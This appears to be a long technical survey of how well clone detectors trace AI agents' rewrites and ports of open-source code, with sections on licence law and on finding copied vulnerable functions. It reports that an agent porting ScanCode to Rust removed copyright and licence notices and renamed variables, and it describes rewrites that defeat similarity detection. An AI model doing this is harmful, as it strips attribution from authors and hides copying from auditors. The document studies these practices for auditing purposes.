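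An auditor should therefore ask how many runs there were and how the publisher chose between them. Blanchard published the full transcripts of his sessions, which makes this kind of selection easier to check for.

### Comparing rewrites with independent programs

Since JPlag often couldn't connect a rewrite to its original, Moumoula and colleagues looked for other traces. They listed the outside libraries each original imports and its distinctive details, such as unusual strings, numbers, function names and configuration values. They then measured retention, the share of these items that also appear in another program. If an original imports 20 libraries and the rewrite imports 11 of them, retention is 55%.

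On average, rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its distinctive facts. Unrelated projects contained only 10% of those imports and 13% of those facts. This looks like strong evidence of where the rewrites came from, and the pattern also held for most rewrites with low JPlag scores.

However, much of this overlap could come from the task, since most face-swapping programs will use the same few image libraries and refer to the same models. The 0% programs, one for each project, served as independent controls to test this. Their author wrote them from the behavioural tests and a description of what the project does. The controls contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites. The next table compares retention of distinctive facts, using a larger set than before.

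| Project | Independent control | Average of nine rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| algo | 17.8% | 49.3% |
| agenticSeek | 71.1% | 42.4% |
| ChatTTS | 42.9% | 49.0% |
| PDFMathTranslate | 48.0% | 31.5% |
| heretic | 74.1% | 53.2% |
| All projects | 49.7% | 44.5% |

Only 19 of the 54 rewrites kept more of the original's distinctive facts than the control for the same project. The AUC for telling rewrites from controls was 0.40 using distinctive facts and 0.45 using imports, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Moumoula and colleagues suggest that the agents moved away from the original's names and constants because the prompt asked for a new architecture, while the controls followed the field's usual conventions.

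Comparing the rewrites with one another didn't reveal their common origin either. Pairs of rewrites of the same project had a median similarity of 8.0%, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different projects.

### How far to trust the controls

The comparison with controls is the weakest part of the study, as the researchers acknowledge. There were only six controls, so the AUC estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for distinctive facts runs from 0.15 to 0.67, so they could still be a moderately useful signal.

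The controls also had a single author, who had read the originals. If the author remembered names or constants from the originals, the controls would share too many facts with them, which could hide a real difference between rewrites and independent programs. A clean-room process, in which the author of the controls never sees the originals, would have avoided this problem.

The author also expanded the controls after seeing the first results, because the original controls were much smaller than the rewrites. Deep-Live-Cam's rewrites kept 8.3 percentage points more of the distinctive facts than the original control, but 2.5 points fewer than the expanded one.

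The researchers accepted a control only if JPlag scored it at 0%. This condition, which an ordinary independent program wouldn't have to meet, may have led the author to avoid natural solutions. It also means the controls can't show what JPlag score is normal for independent programs, which is the figure an auditor most needs.

Most of the models were small or old, including all three in the larger part of the study. A stronger agent might follow the ground-up instruction more fully and leave fewer original files behind, which would lower the scores further. The study also didn't run the agents without access to the original code, so it doesn't show how similar their code would have been if they hadn't seen it.

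### Rewriting from a specification

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu et al., 2026) tested what happens when an agent can't see the original code while rewriting it. The agent, which used GPT-5.6-Sol by default, first read a repository and wrote specifications and tests for its parts. The researchers then hid the source. The agent reorganised the specifications into a new set of modules, wrote the code and repaired it until it passed the tests.

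This is close to a clean room, except that the same agent wrote both the specification and the new code. Hu and colleagues label every result as derived from the source and call the practice "code laundering". "Derived" accurately describes how the code was made, but a court might not treat such a program as a derived work, particularly if the specification described only behaviour.

The benchmark compares each rewrite with its source and with independent repositories from the same field, so it doesn't rely on one author's controls. However, two projects in the same field don't always do exactly the same task. Of the detectors that could run on every pair, the embedding model UniXcoder did best, with an AUC of 0.66.

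Ranking the true source first was again easier than showing that the rewrite came from it. With 20 candidates for each rewrite, UniXcoder ranked the true source first 22% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Hu and colleagues then also required the rewrite to be more similar to its source than any of the independent repositories they had measured for that source were. Only 1% of rewrites met both conditions.

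The specification, which describes the program's behaviour, explains part of the remaining similarity. In a simple comparison of word frequencies, a median of 53% of the overlap came from words that also appeared in the specification. Anyone who built a program from it would probably use many of the same words.

### From Python to Rust

An agent can also translate a project into another programming language, which removes most of the text that detectors compare. In *An AI agent ported our codebase from Python to Rust*, Ombredanne describes how this happened to ScanCode, a tool that finds licences and copyright notices in code. Ombredanne is the lead maintainer of AboutCode, the community that develops ScanCode.

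According to Ombredanne, the agent used ScanCode's large test suite as a specification. It first tried an existing Rust library for detecting licences, but the results weren't as good as ScanCode's. It then followed the original more closely, and the final port reproduced ScanCode's main algorithms and the structure of its code and data. The agent also removed copyright and licence notices, changed variable names, and rewrote or deleted comments.

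The port's developers presented it as an independent rewrite inspired by ScanCode. Ombredanne calls it a mechanical translation and cites the port's commit history, generated code and issue tracker. He reports no similarity measurements and gives only AboutCode's side, so readers can't judge from his article how closely each part of the port follows ScanCode. But a project's development history is still worth checking because it may show copying that is no longer visible in the finished code.

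To see what translation does to a detector, consider `sum_even` in Rust.

```rust
fn sum_even(numbers: &[i64]) -> i64 {
    let mut total = 0;
    for &x in numbers {
        if x % 2 == 0 {
            total += x;
        }
    }
    total
}
```

This is a direct translation of the Python function, but no line is identical. The names, constants and order of the steps are the same, so a person would recognise it immediately. If the agent also changes the names, as it reportedly did with ScanCode, a detector has little left to compare except the structure and a few numbers.

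Many detectors can't compare code written in different languages. Of the tools that Hu and colleagues tested, three could compare only Java with Java. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) explains that traditional text, token and syntax methods work well when two programs share much of their syntax, but programs in different languages often don't. Learned detectors can compare embeddings instead, but they also tend to do worse across languages.

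Hu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. UniXcoder had an AUC of 0.83 on Java programs rewritten in Java, compared with 0.66 on the whole benchmark, which includes translations. Even so, only 9% of the Java rewrites were more similar to their source than the independent repositories were. Translating code into another language makes detection harder, but an agent can hide most of the textual evidence while keeping the same language.

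AboutCode has added a search for AI-generated code to its matching tool, MatchCode, which is meant to find similar algorithms and architecture across languages. Ombredanne says it isn't a complete solution and gives no accuracy figures. A fair test would have to include independently written Rust programs that do the same job as ScanCode, since those might share its algorithms too.

An auditor can also look for unusual behaviour that survived the translation, such as the same wrong answer on a strange input. Such a match is weak evidence if the agent worked from a test suite that requires that answer, because anyone who used the same tests would have reproduced it. Shared mistakes that the tests and documentation don't cover are much harder to explain unless the agent had access to the original code.

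## What a match means for a licence

Suppose an auditor finds that 40 lines of a function written by an agent match code in a public repository. The similarity score doesn't show whether the project owes anything to the author of that code. That depends on whether copyright protects the matching lines, whether the agent copied them, and what terms the author set for their use.

Copyright protects most source code from the moment someone writes it, even without a notice. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (Free Software Foundation Europe [FSFE], 2026) explains that this makes software illegal to share by default, and that a licence gives the missing permission. A match in a repository with no licence can be a bigger problem than a match in a copyleft repository, because the author has given no general permission to redistribute the code.

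Someone who independently writes the same 40 lines as an existing program doesn't infringe its copyright. When a copyright holder has no direct proof of copying, US courts can infer it if the two pieces of code are similar and there is evidence that the other side had access to the original. That evidence could be a record of the agent's session or, for code that came from the model's weights, a match in open training data. A company can infringe without knowing it, since US law doesn't require intent.

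### Forty lines under two licences

Suppose that the agent did copy the 40 lines, that copyright protects them, and that a company uses them in a program whose source code it keeps private. The table compares a common permissive licence with a common copyleft one.

| What the company does with the program | Source under the MIT licence | Source under GPL-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it internally | No duties | No duties |
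| Runs it as a web service | No duties | No duties |
| Sells copies | Include the copyright notice and licence text | Keep the notices, license the whole program under GPL-3.0 and provide its source code |

The MIT licence requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. The company could argue that 40 lines from a project of 100,000 aren't a substantial portion, but adding the notice is much easier than having the argument. Under GPL-3.0, the same 40 lines could affect the licence of the entire program. The AGPL, a related licence, would also require the company to offer the source to people who use the program over a network.

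A GPL match doesn't automatically force the company to publish its code. It can instead stop distributing the program or replace the 40 lines. GPL-3.0 restores the rights of a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice, though claims over copies already sold may remain. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) recommends preparing a procedure for such cases that includes isolating the code, replacing it, adding attribution or obtaining a licence afterwards. Whoever writes the replacement should do so without looking at the original. If an agent rewrites the 40 lines while reading them, it will be unclear whether the new version is also derived from the GPL code.

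It is less clear how far copyleft extends to code that only works with a copyleft program. In *Oracle v. Rimini*, a trial judge ruled that Rimini's software was a derivative work because it interacted and was usable only with Oracle's software. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected that reasoning. An auditor should therefore separate copied code from calls to another program's functions, even though a clone detector may report both as the same kind of match.

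The match may also be in a package that the project installs. Taylor Wessing points out that companies with automatic updates could have received the disputed MIT version of chardet without noticing the licence change. A scanner that reads only the declared licence would report MIT and not flag a problem.

### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. US courts often separate the two in software with a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided in 1992. It has three steps:

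1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the original program at several levels, from individual lines of code up through functions and modules to the program's overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, it removes whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, material in the public domain, choices that efficiency dictates, and choices that outside factors dictate, such as hardware, compatibility or standard programming practice.
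3. **Comparison.** It checks whether the other program copied any of what remains, and how important the copied part is to the original program.

The 40 matching lines might include six that import libraries, 12 that call a web framework in the order it requires, and eight that calculate a checksum exactly as a published standard describes. Filtration would probably remove these 26 lines. The other 14 might contain the original author's own scheme for grouping failed uploads and deciding when to retry them. Anyone may use the idea of retrying uploads, so the court would compare only how those 14 lines implement it.

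Copyright may still protect code that is common only because thousands of people copied it from one author. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a detector's frequency filter, such as the one in Gurioli and colleagues' search tool, as legal filtration.

Independent controls, which are versions written by programmers who haven't seen the original, are more useful here. If several of them contain the same 12 framework calls, the task probably requires those calls. If they all handle failed uploads differently, the original author had a choice, so a match on that part deserves more attention.

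Under this test, a court can find copying in a program's structure even when little of the text matches, so a low similarity score does not rule out infringement. A Type 4 match does not prove infringement, because two programs that behave alike may share only an idea or a method, which copyright does not protect.

The facts of *Altai* resemble today's disputes over rewrites. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai used his former employer's code for about 30% of a new program. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the affected parts. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the rewrite didn't infringe, because it shared too little protected material with Computer Associates' program. Keeping the copied code away from the new programmers made the rewrite easier to defend, but the court still compared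 the programs.

Other courts use different tests for similarity. According to Lemley and Cooper, the Ninth Circuit combines an objective comparison with an ordinary observer's response. *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that the court kept the second part in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a case about a tattoo artist and a photograph of Miles Davis, but that two concurring opinions sharply criticised it. JPlag's percentages do not correspond to either part of the test.

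### Missing notices in *Doe v. GitHub*

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over open-source code the programmers had published on GitHub. They argued that Copilot and OpenAI's Codex could reproduce this code without its authors' names, copyright notices and licence terms, which US law calls copyright management information. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits anyone from intentionally removing or altering this information if they know or should know that doing so will help someone infringe copyright.

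The trial court dismissed this claim because the programmers hadn't shown that the tools produced identical copies of their code. On appeal, they argued that the law doesn't require an identical copy. They added that the companies had used exact copies for training anyway, according to *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (Mealey's, 2025). STM, a publishers' association, supported them, arguing that an identical-copy rule conflicts with the statute's wording and with international treaties.

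Microsoft and GitHub answered that the programmers had shown no identical output, and that applying the law to code that merely resembles a protected work would have "staggering" results, as Mealey's reports in *Microsoft, GitHub Respond To Coders' AI Appeal; Amici Warn Of 'Super-Copyright'* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also backed a narrow reading, and in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) it describes the suit as an attempt to expand the provision into a new source of liability.

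The Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) first found that the programmers had standing, the right to bring the case, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Standing had been uncertain. At the hearing in February, Miller said the programmers would need to show a realistic possibility that Copilot would reproduce their own code without attribution, Courthouse News reported.

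The court then rejected the claim about Copilot's output. Removing a notice means taking it from an existing copy of the work, but in the court's view Copilot creates a new work that never contained the notice. The claim failed even though the complaint gave examples of output that it called "essentially verbatim", so a higher similarity score would probably not have helped the programmers.

Before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Bersh (2026) proposed in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts limit such claims to output that exactly matches the training data, where in Bersh's view the removal of the notice is clear and the developer could have avoided it. A Type 1 match could decide the case under that rule, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the auditor needs evidence that someone removed the notice.

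The programmers also had an "input" theory, that the companies had removed the notices while preparing the training data. The court treated this theory as forfeited, so the programmers couldn't rely on it in this appeal. *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* (Law360) explains that they hadn't made it clear enough that they were pursuing it. The court therefore didn't decide whether removing notices before training breaks the law.

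The ruling in the Copilot lawsuit doesn't decide whether training on public code is lawful. Nor does it decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, since the programmers' remaining claims didn't include infringement. CCIA, an industry group that had filed a brief supporting the companies, overstates the ruling in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (CCIA, 2026), which credits the court with saving AI training. But CCIA acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability, and that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

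Two claims for breach of contract weren't part of the appeal. They rest on the argument that the companies broke open-source licences by reproducing code without attribution. The trial court refused to dismiss the licence claims in 2024, according to *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* (National Law Review). The claims are against the companies that made the tools, so a decision on them may not settle what a company that uses Copilot owes.

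The ruling may also help less when a coding agent copies a file during its task. Suppose the agent opens a file with a copyright notice at the top, copies its functions into the project and leaves the notice out. The original file did contain the notice, and the session record may show exactly when the agent dropped it. A court might not treat this like output from a model's weights. A copyright holder would still have to prove the necessary intent and knowledge, which may be hard if no person saw the agent leave the notice out.

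Anthropic cited the decision one day later in its defence against music publishers, who also accuse it of violating the DMCA (PayAuthors, 2026, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*). On 4 December, the Second Circuit revived two publishers' suit against OpenAI, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of standing (McDermott, 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

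The programmers normally had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing. Without a rehearing request or an extension, they have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Before relying on the ruling, an auditor should check whether the programmers made either request.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model contained a copy of the lyrics, and that reproducing them in its output infringed copyright. But the same month, an English court found that the model behind the image generator Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

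If the German reasoning applied to code, a developer could infringe copyright by making a model that had memorised a copyleft function, even if the model never wrote it out. Lemley and Cooper point out that downloading such a model to a company's server would create another copy. A company that runs open models would then have a reason to care what those models have memorised, and scanning the finished code wouldn't be enough. In the US, fair use, which allows some copying without permission, might still excuse the copy.

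US courts haven't yet decided whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Extraction tests would then become legal evidence, and their details would matter a lot. Completing a function from its first line would be much stronger evidence of a copy than completing it from 250 tokens of the original.

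The Munich decision comes from a court of first instance, so higher courts can still change it. In June 2026, Taylor Wessing expected the legal questions it raises to take years to resolve.

### Who owns the generated code

Whether AI-written code infringes a copyright is a separate question from whether the code itself can be copyrighted. In the US, a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a ruling that a work generated entirely by AI can't be copyrighted. FSFE adds that prompts alone aren't enough to make someone the author, though a person may have rights in their own changes to the output.

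The EU has no specific rule on copyright in works made with AI that applies to all its members. In a 2024 survey by the Council of the EU, most member states thought existing copyright principles were adequate, and that a work made partly with AI could qualify for copyright if the human contribution was significant. FSFE lists the UK and Ireland as exceptions to the requirement for a human author.

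If code has no copyright, there is nothing to license, and anyone may use it. Its publisher can't enforce an MIT notice or a copyleft condition on it. So if a model generated the code in a matching repository, the repository's author may have no rights in the matching lines, whatever the licence file says.

A file can contain code that other people own even if the new code an AI agent wrote in it has no copyright. Suppose a 900-line file contains 40 lines that the agent copied from a GPL project, 60 that an engineer rewrote, and 800 that the agent generated without copying. The GPL author still has rights in the 40 lines. The engineer or their employer may have rights in the 60, and in the US probably nobody owns the 800. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the match with the GPL project on the grounds that AI-written code has no copyright.

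Some companies now document what their engineers contribute and rely more on trade secrets, according to *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* (Law360). A session record could support both kinds of claim, because it can show what a person wrote and what the agent read.

### Licence conflicts in commercial audits

Black Duck, a company that audits commercial software, linked AI coding tools to a rise in licence conflicts in 2026. A program has a licence conflict when the licences of its code are incompatible with one another or with the way a company distributes the program. AI tools could plausibly cause more of these conflicts, because GPT-4-turbo sometimes reproduced copyleft methods in Colombo and colleagues' tests, and agents can install packages without checking their licences.

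Counting licence conflicts doesn't show who or what caused them. An engineer may have added the conflicting package by hand years before the company used AI. The share of programs with a conflict can also rise because programs get larger, even if people and agents choose code the same way as before. If each component independently has a 1% chance of causing a conflict, a program with 100 components has a 63% chance of at least one, and a program with 130 has a 73% chance. AI may be one reason that programs are growing, but then the conflicts could come from ordinary packages and not from copied training data.

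The mix of audited companies may also change from year to year, and a better scanner will find conflicts that an older one missed. To test the claim, an auditor could trace each conflict to the commit that introduced it and check whether an agent wrote that commit. Comparing conflicts per thousand new lines in agent-written and human-written commits from the same projects would then give a much better estimate. The comparison should count installed packages separately from copied snippets, because a rule about approving dependencies would prevent conflicts from packages but not from snippets.

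## Security review of copied and duplicated code

When an agent copies a function into a project, it also copies any vulnerabilities in it. A security scanner can check an installed package by looking up its name and version in a list of known vulnerabilities. A pasted function doesn't appear in the project's list of dependencies, so this check misses it. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single vulnerability affected more than 60,000 open-source projects that had reused code from libpng, an image library.

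Duplicated code causes a related problem, because a bug in one copy needs fixing in all of them. A developer who fixes the copy named in a bug report may not know the others exist. Clone detectors can help with both problems, but they must also be able to tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

### From ReDeBug to MOVERY

Detectors of vulnerable clones start from functions with known vulnerabilities, look for similar code elsewhere, and check whether the fix is missing. *ReDeBug*, by Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, describes an early tool that could search all the packages in an operating system distribution. The tool takes the lines that a security fix removed, along with the surrounding lines, and searches for them in other code. In a separate article about the tool, Jang, Woo and Brumley report that 93 packages still contained a known vulnerability more than 800 days after the first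 patch.

VUDDY (2017) compares whole functions in C and C++. As *On the Effectiveness of Clone Detection for Detecting IoT-related Vulnerable Clones* (2021) explains, VUDDY puts each function into a standard form and computes a fingerprint. It then looks up a key based on the function's length, and compares hashes only if a known vulnerable function has the same key, since functions of different lengths can't be identical. This makes VUDDY fast enough to process a billion lines of code in under 15 hours, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2024). But like other tools that look for equal hashes, it misses Type 3 clones.

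*MOVERY* (Woo, Hong and colleagues) extracts only the core lines of a vulnerability and of its patch, then searches for functions that contain all the vulnerable lines and none of the patch lines. It therefore tolerates more changes elsewhere in the function.

### A fix that changes one argument

In May 2022, Linux developers fixed a vulnerability called CVE-2022-1975 (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities). Tan and colleagues use it to show how similar the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function can be. This is part of the vulnerable version:

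```c
struct sk_buff *msg;
void *hdr;
msg = nlmsg_new(NLMSG_DEFAULT_SIZE, GFP_KERNEL);
if (!msg)
    return -ENOMEM;
```

`GFP_KERNEL` lets the function pause while it waits for memory, but Linux sometimes runs the function when pausing isn't allowed, which can crash the system. The fix replaces `GFP_KERNEL` with `GFP_ATOMIC`, which never waits.

If another project copied the vulnerable version and renamed `msg` to `skb`, a good detector would report the copy but not the fixed version. The table compares the copy and the fixed version with the vulnerable original, using only the lines above.

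| Method | Fixed version | Renamed vulnerable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact line the fix removed | No match | No match |
| Replace every name, then compare | Identical | Identical |
| Count shared keywords, names and literals | 12 of 13, or 92% | 10 of 13, or 77% |
| Replace only local variables, then compare | Different | Identical |

With a threshold of 80%, counting tokens reports the safe version and misses the vulnerable copy. Replacing only local variables works here, but a hash of the whole function would still miss the copy if the other project had added a line.

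Sometimes an auditor can't tell from a function's text whether it is vulnerable. Tan and colleagues point out that developers may undo a patch after fixing the problem somewhere else, which leaves the function identical to the vulnerable version but no longer vulnerable. Small fixes are also hard to detect when an auditor has only the compiled program. *Lares* (2025) gives an example in which the vulnerable and patched functions are so similar that comparing whole functions can't reliably distinguish them, and argues for testing directly for the patch.

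Tan and colleagues ran ReDeBug, VUDDY and two other detectors on nine versions of the Linux kernel and the database Redis. False alarms made up 76.2% of the vulnerabilities the tools reported. They then built a filter that reads the history of each reported function and drops the report if the function has already received the fix. The filter removed 65.1% of the false alarms and no real vulnerabilities.

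The reported false alarm rate after filtering is 26.6%, but this appears to be a share of the original reports. Of every 100 original reports, about 76 were false and 24 were real. The filter leaves about 27 of the false ones, so more than half of the remaining reports are still false.

The filter would also be less useful for code that an agent has just pasted in. The whole function arrives in one commit, so its history in the new project can't show whether the agent copied it before or after the fix. An auditor would have to find the original project and compare the function with the versions from before and after the fix.

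### VulCoCo step by step

Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*, combine embeddings with a language model. Their detector starts with 9,539 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions and follows these steps:

1. It turns every function in the project being checked into a vector, and finds the most similar vulnerable function.
2. It keeps the function only if their similarity is above a threshold, which was 0.85 for real projects.
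3. It discards the function if it is more similar to the fixed version than to the vulnerable one.
4. It shows Claude Sonnet 4 the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the candidate, and asks whether the candidate has the same vulnerability.

The researchers ran VulCoCo and several older tools on ten projects in C, C++ and Java, then checked the reports by hand.

| Detector | Real vulnerable clones | False alarms |
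|---|---|---|
| ReDeBug | 18 | 24 |
| MOVERY | 11 | 12 |
| FIRE, which also checks data flow | 17 | 0 |
| VulCoCo | 127 | 98 |

VulCoCo found far more real clones than the other tools, although 44% of its reports were wrong. Its measured recall was 100%, but only among clones that at least one of the tools had reported.

The language model contributed less than the embeddings. On a separate benchmark of artificial clones, 68% of VulCoCo's top five results were correct with the model and 63% without it. The 68% may be slightly inflated, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote most of the benchmark's clones and judged them.

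Small fixes were a common source of error. On the benchmark, all 15 of VulCoCo's false alarms that the researchers examined involved vulnerable and fixed versions that differed by only one or two lines. In one of the real projects, the original fix had changed a data type. The model misunderstood the purpose of this change and gave a plausible explanation of a different vulnerability, involving array accesses. Current models probably do better, but an auditor should still ask the model which part of the fix is missing.

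A stronger check is to write a test that triggers the vulnerability. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats detecting, confirming and fixing a vulnerability as separate stages, which makes sense because many reports are wrong.

Bui and colleagues also sent 400 proposed fixes to 284 projects. The projects had accepted 75 by June 2025, and the work led to 15 new CVEs. Another 89 fixes were closed without acceptance, mostly because the project never used the vulnerable function. Some maintainers asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw, which a clone match doesn't provide.

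### Whether models reproduce known flaws

A model can also reproduce a vulnerability from its training data, even if the agent never opens the vulnerable file. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan tested Copilot for this in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2023). They collected vulnerabilities that people had introduced into C and C++ projects and had Copilot continue the code leading up to each one. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the fixed code about 25%.

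These rates don't show how often Copilot was reproducing memorized code. The code before a mistake may lead anyone to make the same mistake, and both the vulnerable and fixed versions could have been in the training data. A better test would include vulnerabilities that nobody had fixed when the model's training ended, since only the vulnerable version could have been in the training data. If the model reproduced those much more often than comparable vulnerabilities with published fixes, training on the vulnerable code would be a likely cause.

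Other studies count all vulnerabilities, whether or not the model copied them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) cites an early experiment in which roughly 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable. The experiment used situations where security mattered, so the rate for ordinary code was probably lower.

A model may also repeat mistakes from one program to the next. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) proposes ways to measure whether the same vulnerability recurs in programs that share a feature, in programs of the same general kind, and when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning. It also defines scores for an attack that predicts which vulnerabilities a program contains. If the attack predicts five vulnerabilities, a scanner finds four, and three are on both lists, the attack has found 3/4 of the vulnerabilities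 and 3/5 of its predictions are correct.

Repeated mistakes would matter to an auditor even if the model hadn't copied them. After finding a vulnerability in one program, the auditor could search for it in other programs by the same model. However, the proposed measures use the scanner's findings as ground truth, so they leave out any vulnerabilities the scanner misses.

More recent field studies don't show that agents introduce more flaws than people overall. Kraishan examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the agents' pull requests, 2.9% contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of those from people working on many of the same projects. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its typical pull request was almost ten times as long as a person's. Kraishan searched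 for simple text patterns, so the study didn't confirm that any of this code was exploitable.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code whose comments credited an AI tool with older code from the same projects. The security scanner CodeQL raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human-written code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal. Many of the alerts were about unused code, which is rarely dangerous. The results varied by language, with more high-risk alerts in AI-written C and fewer in AI-written Java and Python.

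Both field studies measure code that developers had already chosen to submit or keep, and neither traces flaws to their sources. They therefore don't show how often models reproduce specific vulnerabilities, and their overall rates could look good even if some flaws were exact copies.

### Clone genealogies in projects with agents

A clone genealogy follows a group of copies through a project's history. It can show who introduced the copies, how long they lasted and whether later changes reached all of them. *An Empirical Study of Code Clone Genealogies in Human–AI Collaborative Development* (Sousa, Uchoa and colleagues, 2026) traced genealogies in six projects in which people and agents both made many changes. The study took one commit from each of 989 merged pull requests and used NiCad to find functions of at least six lines that were at least 70% similar.

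Of the study's 350 clone lineages, each a group of copies followed over time, only 50 (14.29%) first appeared in a pull request from an agent. Agents made about half of the 989 pull requests (516 according to the study's table, 473 according to its text), so they apparently introduced disproportionately few of the clones.

| Project | Agents' share of pull requests | Lineages first seen in human changes | Lineages first seen in agent changes |
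|---|---|---|---|
| airbyte | 42% | 61 | 4 |
| aspire | 58% | 37 | 1 |
| flexile | 57% | 46 | 2 |
| marimo | 41% | 13 | 37 |
| mlflow | 58% | 114 | 5 |
| testfx | 56% | 29 | 1 |
| All projects | 52% | 300 | 50 |

The comparison has a serious problem, because "first seen" means first seen in the sampled commits. If a clone existed before the first sampled commit, the study credits it to whoever made that commit. This could explain why either people or agents account for at least 74% of the lineages in every project, even though they made similar numbers of changes. Marimo alone accounts for 37 of the agents' 50 lineages, possibly just because its first sampled commit came from an agent. Counting only clones that appeared after the first sampled commit would be a much better test.

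The survival rates don't show a clear difference either. At the end of the study, 76% of the agents' lineages and 80% of the human ones still existed. With only 50 agent lineages, two more survivors would have made the rates equal. Survival is also a weak measure of a clone's quality, since a lineage can end when someone removes a copy or when the copies change until they no longer match.

The most useful result for security is that, in lineages that first appeared in human changes, about 55% of later edits by either people or agents left the copies different from one another. Some of these differences were probably intentional. But if such an edit fixes a vulnerability in only one copy, the others remain vulnerable.

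Even after developers fix one copy of a vulnerability, the others can be hard to find. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) gave two detectors the first patch for vulnerabilities that needed patches in several places, then checked whether they could find the places that developers patched later. Both did poorly, possibly because the code in those places differed too much. An auditor should therefore also search for other calls to the same risky function and other places that handle the same input.

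### Less copying, or more rewriting

Mao and colleagues found that 14.29% of lines in AI-written code were duplicates, compared with 27.57% in human-written code. Most of the difference came from code repeated across files.

The comparison used human-written code from the same project as the AI code, in the same language and of similar length, from before the project's first commit with marked AI code. This is a reasonable comparison, but the labels cover only code whose developers credited an AI tool in a comment. Most of those comments named general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to agents that edit a whole project. In manual checks, the AI label was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

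In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar logic instead of similar text and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. For each pull request, they used embeddings to compare every new function with every function already in the project, and kept the highest similarity. These values averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

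That difference is weaker evidence of duplicated logic than it looks. Both averages are low, and a pull request that adds many functions has more chances to get a high score. If the researchers gave pull requests without new functions a score of zero, the gap could simply mean that agents add new functions more often. Counting the new functions that do the same job as an existing one, and running them to confirm it, would be more informative.

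Both studies could still be right. An agent that doesn't know about an existing function may write its own version, which creates a Type 4 clone but no duplicated text. Huang and colleagues warn that a developer could then fix the original and miss the agent's version. They also found that reviewers responded to agents' pull requests with slightly less anger and disgust than to people's. The researchers suggest that reviewers overlook the duplication, but a comment's tone doesn't show what the reviewer noticed.

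The repository study by Ji and colleagues can't resolve the disagreement. In code that their detector flagged as AI-written, between 15% and 35% of methods had a clone in the same repository. The study doesn't give the rate for other code, so we can't tell whether this is high. The labels are also unreliable. The detector tends to flag predictable text, so it may flag repetitive code, which contains many clones whoever wrote it. In one repository, it flagged 82% of the code as AI-written in October 2021, only months after GitHub launched Copilot.

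The same problem affects the result for known vulnerabilities. The detector flagged about 11% of the files with vulnerabilities from a US government database as AI-written. This figure doesn't show whether AI-written code is more or less likely to be vulnerable, because there are no reliable labels and no rate for files without known vulnerabilities to compare it with.

### What a clone search misses

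A search for vulnerable clones can find only known vulnerabilities. It will miss a new flaw that an agent writes, or a copied one that nobody has reported. An auditor should therefore keep the list of copied functions and check it again when new vulnerabilities become public. If the list also records where each function came from, the auditor can watch the original projects for fixes.

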